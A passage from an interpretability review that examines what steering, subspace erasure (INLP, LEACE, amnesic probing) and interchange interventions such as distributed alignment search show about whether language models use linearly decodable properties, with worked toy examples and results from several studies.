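Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for a correctness direction in a much smaller model, which allowed a more thorough search. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to play a game in which it tries to reach a target by combining numbers from a set of six with arithmetic. The model can backtrack by writing a special token. Probes predicted whether its final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of its working.

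The steering vectors were probe weights, mean differences, and vectors optimised directly to make correct final answers more probable. The experiments varied the position, component and strength of steering. None of the settings shown for attention heads corrected more than 5 of 256 problems. The best optimised vector corrected 5 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong, while the mean difference corrected 5 and made 4 wrong. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

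Nwadike and colleagues found that steering changed how often the model backtracked, but not in a way that reliably improved its reasoning. This may be because a fixed vector can't contain the right steps for different problems. To reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, the model can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75, but another problem needs different steps. The model could still have an accurate internal signal of whether it is on track, and even use it to decide when to backtrack, without that signal determining what it does next. A better test of whether the model uses such a signal would be to check if steering makes it backtrack at the right moments.

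*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) studies the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett computed the difference between Gemma 3 4B's mean activations for paper and settled outcomes, and this direction separated new prompts of the two kinds. They then added it to the model's activations while the model chose a wager of up to 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk. The median change was zero for both choices at every strength. The mean wager rose slightly whether they pushed towards "settled" or towards "paper", whereas a direction that controlled the behaviour should raise the wager when pushed one way and lower it when pushed the other.

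There are two problems with interpreting this result as a representation that the model ignores. The models Walsh and Barkett tested did not reproduce the human pattern, so there was no realization effect for the direction to control. The probe also predicted the wording of the prompt, not the choice, so the experiment lacks a direction that predicts the behaviour. Within matched pairs of prompts, the difference in probe score was almost uncorrelated with the difference in wager (0.07) or in risk (0.001).

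The measurements were also rough. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled, steering at +100 raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. Without steering, the model did barely better than chance on this question. In the main task, the prompt required exactly two whole numbers, but about a third of replies at one steering strength did not follow this format.

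### Do models become readable before they become steerable?

Pythia is a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout their training, so researchers can test when a direction starts to affect the output. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Linear probes on four simple tasks had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first snapshot, after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. The models' own answers took much longer to become informative. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the output scores rose from 0.524 to 0.909.

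Xun then added the probe's direction at the layer where the probe had read it, and compared the effect on the answer with that of random directions. The effects did not detectably differ in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and snapshot. Four of the other five effects had the wrong sign, all within the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was positive, in the largest model at step 8,000, but was no longer detectable by step 16,000. With 48 comparisons at this threshold, about two detectable differences would be expected by chance.

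The directions remained readable throughout training, but this kind of steering had no detectable effect at any model size, even at the end. The paper's title says that representations become readable before they become causal, but the experiment therefore doesn't show such a delay.

The early probes also need a different explanation from the one the title suggests. When the model's own answers are close to guessing, a nearly perfect probe is probably detecting something simple in the prompt. The relative size of the push also changed over time. In the largest model, the typical activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of length 1 went from about 26 times that size to less than half of it. For the combinations without an effect, Xun reports no response at any strength tested. But the noise floor in the largest model was 0.033, twice the largest effect that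 a probe's direction had in any model.

### Steering where the logit lens reads nothing

The opposite mismatch also occurs. A function vector is a difference between mean activations that makes a model perform a task without seeing examples of it. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed function vectors for 12 tasks, including giving antonyms, naming capitals and forming the past tense. For each task, Nadaf subtracted the mean activation on prompts without examples from the mean on prompts with 15 worked examples. Nadaf then added the vectors to the models' activations on prompts without examples, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

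Nadaf tested whether the answer was readable without steering by using the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to intermediate activations. A task counted as readable if, at the best layer, the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring in more than 10% of cases. It counted as steerable if the vector produced more than 10% correct answers. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, the two tests agreed on 59, while 10 were steerable but not readable and 3 were readable but not steerable. The conference abstract of *Steerable but Not Decodable* nonetheless reports that steering "routinely succeeds" where the lens fails.

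Another difference is that the lens is used to detect the answer, such as "cold", while the vector seems to carry an instruction, such as "give the opposite". The most effective vectors act in layers 2 to 8, and the answer usually becomes readable only in layers 28 to 32. An instruction can work before the model has computed the answer. Nadaf's other evidence fits this. Vectors with over 90% steering accuracy still gave incoherent lists of words when passed through the unembedding. Steering also worked best on tasks that the model could partly do without help, as one would expect from Shafran and Geva's responsiveness factor.

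Nadaf trained a small nonlinear network to recover the answers the lens missed, with a control task to rule out memorisation, and it succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases. The network may have had too little data for the other 5, since each task had only 60 to 95 word pairs. Because the network was nonlinear, its successes don't show that a linear probe would have worked. A probe could almost certainly read the task, as opposed to the answer, because the vector is the mean difference between prompts with and without examples, and a probe should easily distinguish those two kinds of prompt.

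Anyone who monitors a model with the logit lens may miss steering that changes its answers. In Mistral, steering made the answers much more readable at intermediate layers. In Llama and Gemma, steering changed the final answers just as successfully on the tasks that were steerable but unreadable, but it left the logit lens readings almost unchanged.

### What a failed push shows

When steering fails, the model may not use the information, or the intervention may have been a poor way to change it. The second explanation is often plausible. In Llama, Sadeghi and Becker's best truthfulness probe had almost no steering effect, but the mean difference worked better. Shafran and Geva's "green" direction worked much better at one token than at another. Redundancy can also hide a representation that the model uses. Suppose a network holds three copies of x and refuses when at least two are positive.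 On a harmless request all three are −1, so raising one to +1 doesn't make the network refuse, even though it reads all three.

Xun answers this objection by arguing that a push along the probe's direction is the most direct test available, because it is the shortest push that changes the probe's score by a given amount. If it fails, we can't assume that a direction that predicts a behaviour also changes it. Xun is right about this, but the shortest way to change a probe's score is generally not the shortest way to change the model's answer, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the model uses the property in some other form.

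This objection can be taken too far, because any negative result can be blamed on the intervention. A failed push is more informative if the same method works for another behaviour in the same model, if several kinds of direction fail at strengths that do change the output, and if the experiment could have detected an effect of a useful size. Liu's study comes closest to meeting these conditions, since steering towards refusal worked with the same code and the medical pushes changed many answers without improving them. Xun's study did not test a mean-difference direction, and its results for the large models are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. In Walsh and Barkett's study, the positive control barely worked.

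When Liu removed the component of the activation along the overthinking direction, accuracy fell by 3.6 points (p = 0.01), while removing ten random directions changed it by +0.3 on average. So accuracy seems to depend on something along this direction, even though pushing along it doesn't help. Liu calls the procedure LEACE in the abstract, after a more careful method for erasing linear information, but explains in a footnote that it was a plain projection along the mean difference and that full LEACE remains untested. A variant that partly corrected for the spread within each class lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which could be chance (p = 0.12).

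Liu also trained a small nonlinear network to edit the activations. This raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025), correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. The gain suggests that a fixed vector was too simple to correct these mistakes. But the network has about half a million weights, and it may have learned to supply a correction that the original model never computes.

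## What does removing a subspace show?

Erasure removes information from an activation, whereas steering adds something to it. Researchers use erasure to test whether the model still behaves normally without that information. If the model uses a direction on ordinary inputs, erasing it should change the behaviour, as when Liu's plain projection lowered accuracy on medical questions. The strength of this evidence depends on what else the erasure removes and what it leaves behind.

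### From one projection to many

The simplest erasure subtracts an activation's component along a direction v of length one:

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

Subtracting (v·h)v from an activation h, where v is a unit vector, sets its score v·h to zero. A score of zero may be unusual for the model, so researchers often subtract (v·(h − μ))v instead, where μ is the average activation. Every activation then gets the average score, v·μ.

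Removing the best probe's direction as v can leave some of the information in place. In the two-unit refusal example, removing the direction (1, −0.8) leaves activations that still differ along (0.8, 1). Refusals score higher on average along that direction, and a new probe reaches an AUROC of 0.63.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, solved this problem by repetition. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

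1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove from every activation the directions that the classifier reads.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier beats always guessing the most common label.

This can remove far more than necessary. In the two-unit example, a second round removes the only remaining direction, so every activation becomes identical.

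*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared a single projection along the mean difference with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. The single projection was enough to stop linear classifiers from detecting gender. After INLP reached the same point, its further rounds had about the same effect as random projections.

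### LEACE

The mean projection still changes activations more than it has to. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest sufficient change. LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure, and for two classes its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − Δ × w·(h − μ) / (w·Δ), with w = Σₕ⁻¹Δ.

Here Δ is the mean difference and Σₕ is the covariance of all activations pooled together, assuming it has an inverse. The weights w are proportional to the Fisher discriminant, and Δ is the corresponding pattern. LEACE therefore uses the filter w to measure how much of the property is present, and subtracts that amount along the pattern Δ. If the activations average zero and the units are uncorrelated with variance 1, the filter and pattern point in the same direction, and LEACE becomes the simple subtraction above, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

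The table compares the methods on the two-unit example, with both units measured from their averages.

| Method | Activation afterwards | Mean squared change | Best linear AUROC left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (h₁, h₂) | 0 | 0.88 |
| Remove the best probe's direction | only the part along (0.8, 1) | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2.25 | 0.50 |
| Remove the mean difference | (0, h₂) | 1.25 | 0.50 |
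| LEACE | (0.8h₂, h₂) | 0.61 | 0.50 |

LEACE replaces the first unit's value with the best linear prediction from the second unit's value. If both units respond to prompt length, the first keeps that response and loses only what distinguished refusals from compliances.

### What the guarantee covers

Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Their method, LEACE, makes the means equal with the smallest mean squared change of any edit that multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant.

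If the classes have equal mean activations, no linear probe can beat a constant prediction on expected convex loss, such as the loss that logistic regression minimises. This is because replacing each activation with its class mean never increases the probe's expected loss, and when the means are equal, the probe then gives every input the same output.

Accuracy and AUROC are not convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that linear scores can still be informative, as measured by AUROC, when the two classes have equal means. Suppose every compliance scores 0, two-thirds of refusals score −1 and the rest score +2. Both classes average 0, but if they are equally common, classifying only negative scores as refusals is right 83% of the time.

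The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be unreadable across a set of biographies but still readable among those of nurses.

Removing a subspace can stop linear classifiers from detecting a concept while leaving information that a nonlinear classifier can use. Suppose a model's activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when it refuses and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it complies, with each pair equally likely. Both means are (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, yet the product of the two coordinates is always 1 when the model refuses and −1 when it complies. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar result with word vectors. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

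The MLPs in a transformer are nonlinear, so later layers may be able to recover a property even after LEACE has made it undetectable to every linear probe. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no small edit to the activations can prevent every nonlinear function from recovering the property unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used erasure to test whether BERT relies on a linguistic property to predict words. They removed the property from BERT's last layer with INLP and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. In the main experiment the word was visible in the input, so the unedited model was right 94% of the time.

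| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Fine part of speech | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
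| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing the boundary information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal on word prediction was close to zero (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out even a fairly strong correlation, and INLP removed very different numbers of directions for each. The evidence that a property can be decodable without mattering to word prediction therefore comes more from the phrase boundaries than from the correlation.

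Even that result depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and BERT had to infer it from context, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions.

A second control supplied the true labels alongside the edited activations and retrained the output layer. For most properties, word accuracy returned to or exceeded its original level, which shows that the labels were enough to make up for the damage. But a retrained layer may learn to use labels that the original layer never used, so the control is weak evidence about the original model.

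*Much Easier Said than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) found a similar mismatch for single units in image networks. Switching off highly selective units reduced performance only slightly, and only in some cases. The units that probes picked out overlapped only weakly with those the networks depended on. Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity was a better guide to which units the networks depended on.

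### How much of the harm was damage?

Erasing grammatical relations removed nearly all of BERT's 768-unit activation. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with methods that alter the activations less. Each cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

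| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (240–779 directions) | 9% / 5% | 15% / 5% | 73% / 90% |
| Mean projection (12–45) | 79% / 94% | 65% / 94% | 87% / 94% |
| LEACE (12–45) | 87% / 94% | 71% / 94% | 90% / 94% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted property for two of the three properties, so the performance drops for those two are not evidence that BERT used them. Erasing grammatical relations caused a drop of 85 points with INLP but only 7 with LEACE, which suggests that most of the INLP drop came from damage to other information. But removing each property with LEACE still did more harm than removing random directions.

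The remaining harm also varies by part of speech, as one would expect. After LEACE removed linear information about coarse parts of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points, while accuracy on verbs did not change. Grammar narrows the choice of determiner to a few words, but many different verbs can fit the same place in a sentence.

Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted each layer's eraser on activations that had already passed through the earlier erasers, because each edit changes what later layers receive. Scrubbing increased the loss of LLaMA-7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. The two larger LLaMA models gave similar results.

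When LEACE removed part-of-speech information from Pythia-6.9B's activations, loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66. Losing part-of-speech information can't explain a loss higher than that, so the edits must also have disrupted other computations. LEACE minimizes the change to activations, but this doesn't necessarily minimize the change to everything else the model does.

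### Harm, no harm and repair

Neither outcome of an erasure has only one explanation:

| After removal | Possible explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour gets worse | The model uses the property | Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its loss, while random erasure didn't (Belrose and colleagues) |
| Behaviour gets worse | Removal damaged other information | Removing fine parts of speech with INLP did less harm than removing random directions (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) |
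| No change | The model doesn't use the property there | BERT's last layer predicted visible words equally well without phrase boundaries (Elazar and colleagues) |
| No change | A second copy remains | New classifiers could often still read a property after the first INLP projection (Ravfogel and colleagues) |
| No change | Later layers repair the loss | Probes on BERT's later layers could read parts of speech again after erasure in an early layer (Elazar and colleagues) |

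The examples for a second copy and for repair show only that a probe can still read the property after the removal, not that the remaining signal keeps the behaviour intact. The signal left after one INLP projection may not be a separate copy. In the two-unit example, it was part of the same mean difference, and it remained because the first probe pointed in a different direction from that difference. LEACE removes all linear copies at the site where it is applied, but it leaves nonlinear copies and copies at other token positions.

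Two experiments together give stronger evidence for repair than either does alone. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on later layers. The probes' accuracy was 6 to 13 points below normal, compared with 17 to 46 points when the erasure came later. Belrose and colleagues found that applying LEACE at a single layer barely changed BERT's word predictions until layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11. Both results would be expected if later layers rebuild the information after an early erasure, perhaps from other positions or nonlinear traces. However, the experiments used different erasure methods, and in the version with hidden words, later layers did not recover well from an erasure in layer 2.

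Concept scrubbing partly closes this route, because if a layer rebuilds the property in linear form, the next eraser removes it again.

### Removing the sign that a name has appeared before

A harmful result can also contradict the hypothesis behind the experiment. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, but early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name, John. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time.

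A linear classifier could detect from the activation at the second "John" whether the name had appeared before. Subtracting the direction lowered accuracy to 29.0% at the basic strength and 23.0% at four times that strength, although removing this information should have raised accuracy if it had caused the mistake. Subtracting shuffled-label, orthogonal or random directions had almost no effect.

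The direction therefore seems to have helped the model slightly, even though the model performed below chance. Subtracting it at the basic strength reduced the number of correct answers by only about eight on 300 prompts. Dahiya and Blondin also fitted the direction on those same prompts, and the largest subtraction probably does more than erase the information.

Something else in the activation at that position did contribute to the mistake. Replacing the whole activation with random vectors of the same length in three early layers made the model prefer the right name on average. The same replacement made the fully trained model prefer the wrong name. Dahiya and Blondin attribute the early mistake to attention heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing those heads' outputs with their averages over prompts without a repeated name shifted the model's preference toward the right name.

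### Necessary and sufficient subspaces

Removing a subspace tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. To test whether it is sufficient, researchers remove everything except the subspace. A model can use a subspace that is neither. For example, the earlier network refuses when at least two of its three copies of x are positive, so no single copy is necessary or sufficient.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on Llama-3.1 70B in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*. They gave the model up to 48 descriptions paired with words, then asked it to name the object in a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, it was right 88% of the time. They looked for a subspace in which the concepts kept the same arrangement from the middle layers to the late ones, and compared it with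 random subspaces of equal dimension.

Removing the subspace lowered the log probability of the right word by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers. If the logarithm is natural, the probability fell to less than 37% of its original value. Keeping only the subspace left performance nearly normal in all but the final layers.

Removing the subspace did not make performance collapse, which Xu and colleagues interpret as partial redundancy or compensation by other pathways. Removal reduced performance less when the prompt contained more examples. This more naturally suggests that the model depended less on the subspace, though Xu and colleagues treat it as part of the evidence that the model relied on it more robustly.

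The edits changed only the activation at the last token, so attention in later layers could still retrieve information from the rest of the prompt. This could explain some of the resilience after removal. It also limits the claim of sufficiency, because the subspace was enough at that position with the prompt's other activations intact.

The random subspaces are also an unfair comparison, even though they have the same number of dimensions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours directions with high variance, whereas a random subspace contains, on average, only a share of the variance proportional to its dimension. Removing the conceptual subspace therefore probably changes the activation much more than removing a random one, and keeping only the conceptual subspace probably preserves much more of it. A better control would match the share of variance as well as the number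 of dimensions.

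## What does swapping a subspace between two runs show?

Erasure can leave an activation in a state that no input would produce. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, instead uses values the model computed on another input. A researcher runs the model on a base input, replaces all or part of one activation with its value from a run on a source input, and lets the later layers finish the computation. In whole-state patching, the researcher replaces the entire activation, as Ma and Rui did at the line break of a couplet.

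To swap only a subspace, let h_b and h_s be the base and source activations, and let the columns of P be directions at right angles to one another that span the subspace. The new activation is

h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

For a single direction v, the new activation is h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v. It has the source's score on v and matches the base in every direction perpendicular to v.

### Predicting the result of a swap

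The prediction comes from a small algorithm the model might be running. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses addition as an example. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add to 11, so the algorithm carries a 1 to the tens. In 18 + 11 = 29, it carries nothing. If a model stores the carry in some subspace, copying the activations in that subspace from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 81. An answer of 29 would mean the swap had copied the whole problem, and an answer of 91 would mean it had changed nothing relevant.

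Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the subspace that makes this score high. It keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts initially random directions step by step so that the swap makes the predicted output more probable. Because DAS is fitted to the effect of the swap, it is better than a linear probe, which is fitted to labels, at finding directions that change the output. Fitting to that effect also causes most of the problems below.

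### The colour of the cup in the painting

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, report a success with DAS. They gave models short texts in which an object has two colours, such as a cup that is blue in reality and green in a painting. They hypothesise that the model stores both colours and uses a separate variable to select which one to report. They trained DAS to make Qwen2.5-3B report the colour that belongs to the source's context, and a subspace of at most four dimensions controlled which colour the model gave.

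Steele and colleagues compared swapping this subspace with swapping random ones and with swapping along the mean difference. They also measured how often a swap that doesn't isolate the mechanism still changes the answer, and counted only the margin above that baseline. In other controls, they reversed the order of the two sentences, in case the model only tracked which colour came first. They also used texts that described two objects in four different colours, in case it only recorded which colours had occurred.

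Steele and colleagues trained subspaces on four kinds of context: fiction, belief, the past and the counterfactual. The most persuasive result is that a subspace trained on one kind also controlled the others, with a transfer index of 0.71 to 0.89 across three model families, well above the level for random subspaces. A subspace that only exploited a quirk of sentences about paintings would be unlikely to work for sentences about yesterday.

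In Qwen, the swap may act on a choice that the model has nearly finished making, because it took place at layer 34 of 36, where it flipped the most answers. A stricter test checked whether separate subspaces control the real and the painted colour. It succeeded only in part, and Steele and colleagues don't claim to have fully separated the two.

### How a swap can work through unused directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network in which a swap succeeds for the wrong reason. The network turns a number x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so the output always equals x. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second could change the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

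In one example, the base input is 1 and the source input is 3. The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) weights the first two units equally. The projection of the activations onto v is 0.71 in the base run and 2.12 in the source run. The swap multiplies v by the difference, 1.41, and adds the result, (1, 1, 0), to the base run's activations.

| What the swap copies from the source | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
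|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Everything | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |

Swapping either of the first two units alone doesn't change the output, but swapping along the direction that mixes them gives 3, the same output as swapping the third unit. The first unit's value differs between the inputs, and the swap writes part of that difference into the second unit, which feeds into the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit causally disconnected and the second dormant.

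In the invented refusal network with activation (x, x, 0), swapping along the unused direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) from a harmful request into a harmless one raises the output from −1 to 0.92, so the network refuses. An interchange intervention is therefore no better than steering at detecting that this direction is unused.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like Dahiya and Blondin's, where the right continuation is the name that appears only once. According to an earlier analysis, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but doesn't contribute much. DAS still found a direction in the MLP's hidden units that seemed to carry the signal.

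The source prompts had the two names in the opposite order, so a successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each swap removed. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Swapped part | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
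| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it that they ignore | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 hidden units into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. If a direction works by itself, it should work about as well without its component in those dimensions, since that component can't affect later layers. In this case, removing it eliminated most of the effect. Copying the whole MLP activation, which includes the learned direction, even strengthened the right answer slightly.

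### Is it an illusion?

According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a faithful representation doesn't have to be orthogonal to the dimensions that later layers ignore, so a swap that uses those dimensions isn't necessarily flawed. The toy network supports this. The mean difference between its activations on two inputs is along (1, 0, 1), which lies partly along the ignored first unit. Few people would call the mean difference an illusion for that reason.

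The labels "disconnected" and "dormant" also depend on the choice of coordinates, as Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote. We can describe the same hidden layer with three new axes: v, (1, −1, 2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. The activation is then (0.71x, 1.22x, 0), and the output is 1.41 times the first coordinate plus 1.73 times the third. The supposedly illusory v now carries x to the output by itself. The original third unit, which seemed to be the true carrier, is now a mix of a coordinate that the output ignores and one that is always zero. The network hasn't changed, so we can't use its behaviour to decide which of the two directions is the real one.

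I think this reply works for the toy network but not for GPT-2's MLP. Makelov and colleagues point out that a similar change of coordinates in GPT-2 would have to mix different components, such as the MLP's hidden units and the residual stream. Also, copying the toy network's entire hidden layer moves the output as far as copying v does, but copying GPT-2's entire MLP activation doesn't move the answer towards the wrong name at all.

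A defender could still argue that the MLP contains two signals that cancel each other, and that the swap reveals one of them. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) quotes Wu and colleagues, who would treat well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible, because almost every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair. Even if the MLP did contain both signals, they would cancel on ordinary inputs, so the swap would show what the model can be made to do and not how it normally chooses the name.

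### When a part has more effect than the whole

Swapping the learned residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than swapping the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this is common. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, the published DAS scores are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. These higher scores do not necessarily mean that DAS has isolated the relevant variable from interfering information.

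A simple sum gives another explanation. Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the change in the activation, and let w be the gradient of the output, which records how strongly the output responds to a small change in each unit. Swapping along a direction d changes the output by approximately

(w·d)(d·Δ).

These effects, summed over a full set of orthogonal directions, equal w·Δ, the effect of swapping the whole activation. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

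In the toy network, the effects of swapping each direction separately add up exactly to the effect of swapping the whole state. Going from x = 1 to x = 3, the third unit contributes +2, the equal mix of the first two contributes +2, and the remaining direction, (0.71, −0.71, 0), contributes −2, for a total of +2. Swapping the direction with the largest effect, roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), raises the output by 4.2, from 1 to 5.2, while swapping the whole state raises it only to 3. The effect is larger because the swap takes the difference between the inputs from one part of the state and adds it to another part where the output is more sensitive, not because this direction isolates x better than the third unit does.

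When all pairs share one output direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole state, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the output direction and the average change in the activation. At the last layer and position, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° on tasks with two possible answers. The formula then allows a single direction to have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state. It predicted the largest effect they could find to within a few per cent in the typical case, before any training.

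### Changing only the training objective

The training loss affects how much of that range DAS uses. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the predicted output. This loss keeps falling as that output becomes more probable, even when the swap already has a larger effect than replacing the entire input would.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using different objectives but the same random starting directions. They measured each effect as the change in the log odds of the source's answer against the base's, in units of T, the change from replacing the whole input. At the last layer and position, replacing the whole activation has an effect of exactly T, because the model computes its output from that activation alone.

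With cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect was 1.6 to 3.0 T depending on the model. When the objective penalised the squared distance from T, the effect differed from T by a median of 3%. The model and starting directions were the same, so most of the excess must come from the objective.

The explanation more favourable to DAS is that the whole state contains a second feature that pushes towards the base's answer, and that DAS avoids it. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, for example, the subject changes from one noun to another as well as from singular to plural. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed. The excess remained about the same, and changing only the noun had no effect on the answer on average. These results rule out interference from the noun, although other features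 of plural words could still contribute.

Inside a network, patching the whole state at one site no longer has an effect of exactly T, because information can also flow through other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this effect at 18,221 sites in six small models. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of them. DAS trained to match T still had a larger effect than the whole state, because patching most single sites produces only part of T. When DAS was trained to match the whole state's effect at each site, its effect came close to that value, as did that of the mean difference, which needs no training.

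Much of the excess depended on changes in attention. Swapping a learned direction can make the last position attend more to the changed word than copying the whole state does. To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the swaps with the attention weights frozen at their values from the base run. Freezing removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the effect of copying the whole state.

### What to report next to a learned effect

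Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check in three steps:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, either alone or as the effect it adds when another part of the sentence is swapped at the same layer.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this value, and attribute anything above 1 to the direction that the objective chose.
3. If the learned direction has an effect but the whole state doesn't, don't treat the result as evidence that the model uses the site.

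They also recommend freezing attention in every case. The table applies the check to Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first four rows come from a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished", and the last row comes from a sentence about a doctor. All effects are in units of T.

| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
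| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Last position, final layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

Whole-state patching suggests that the adjective "sweet" at layer 8 matters more than the verb "cherished" at layer 10, but a map of the learned effects alone would suggest the opposite. The last two rows show learned effects at sites where patching the whole state has no effect. There were 4,300 such sites, though most of the effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

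Interchange accuracy only counts whether an answer flips, so it can miss cases where patching a learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state. If whole-state patching already flips every answer, the learned direction can't score higher, no matter how much further it shifts the log odds.

The check measures the size of an effect, so a direction can pass it without being the one the model uses. In the toy network, for example, swapping along v has exactly the same effect as swapping everything. A direction can also be useful despite failing the check. Swapping the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than swapping the whole state, but Makelov and colleagues concluded from further experiments that the direction was faithful to the model's computation.

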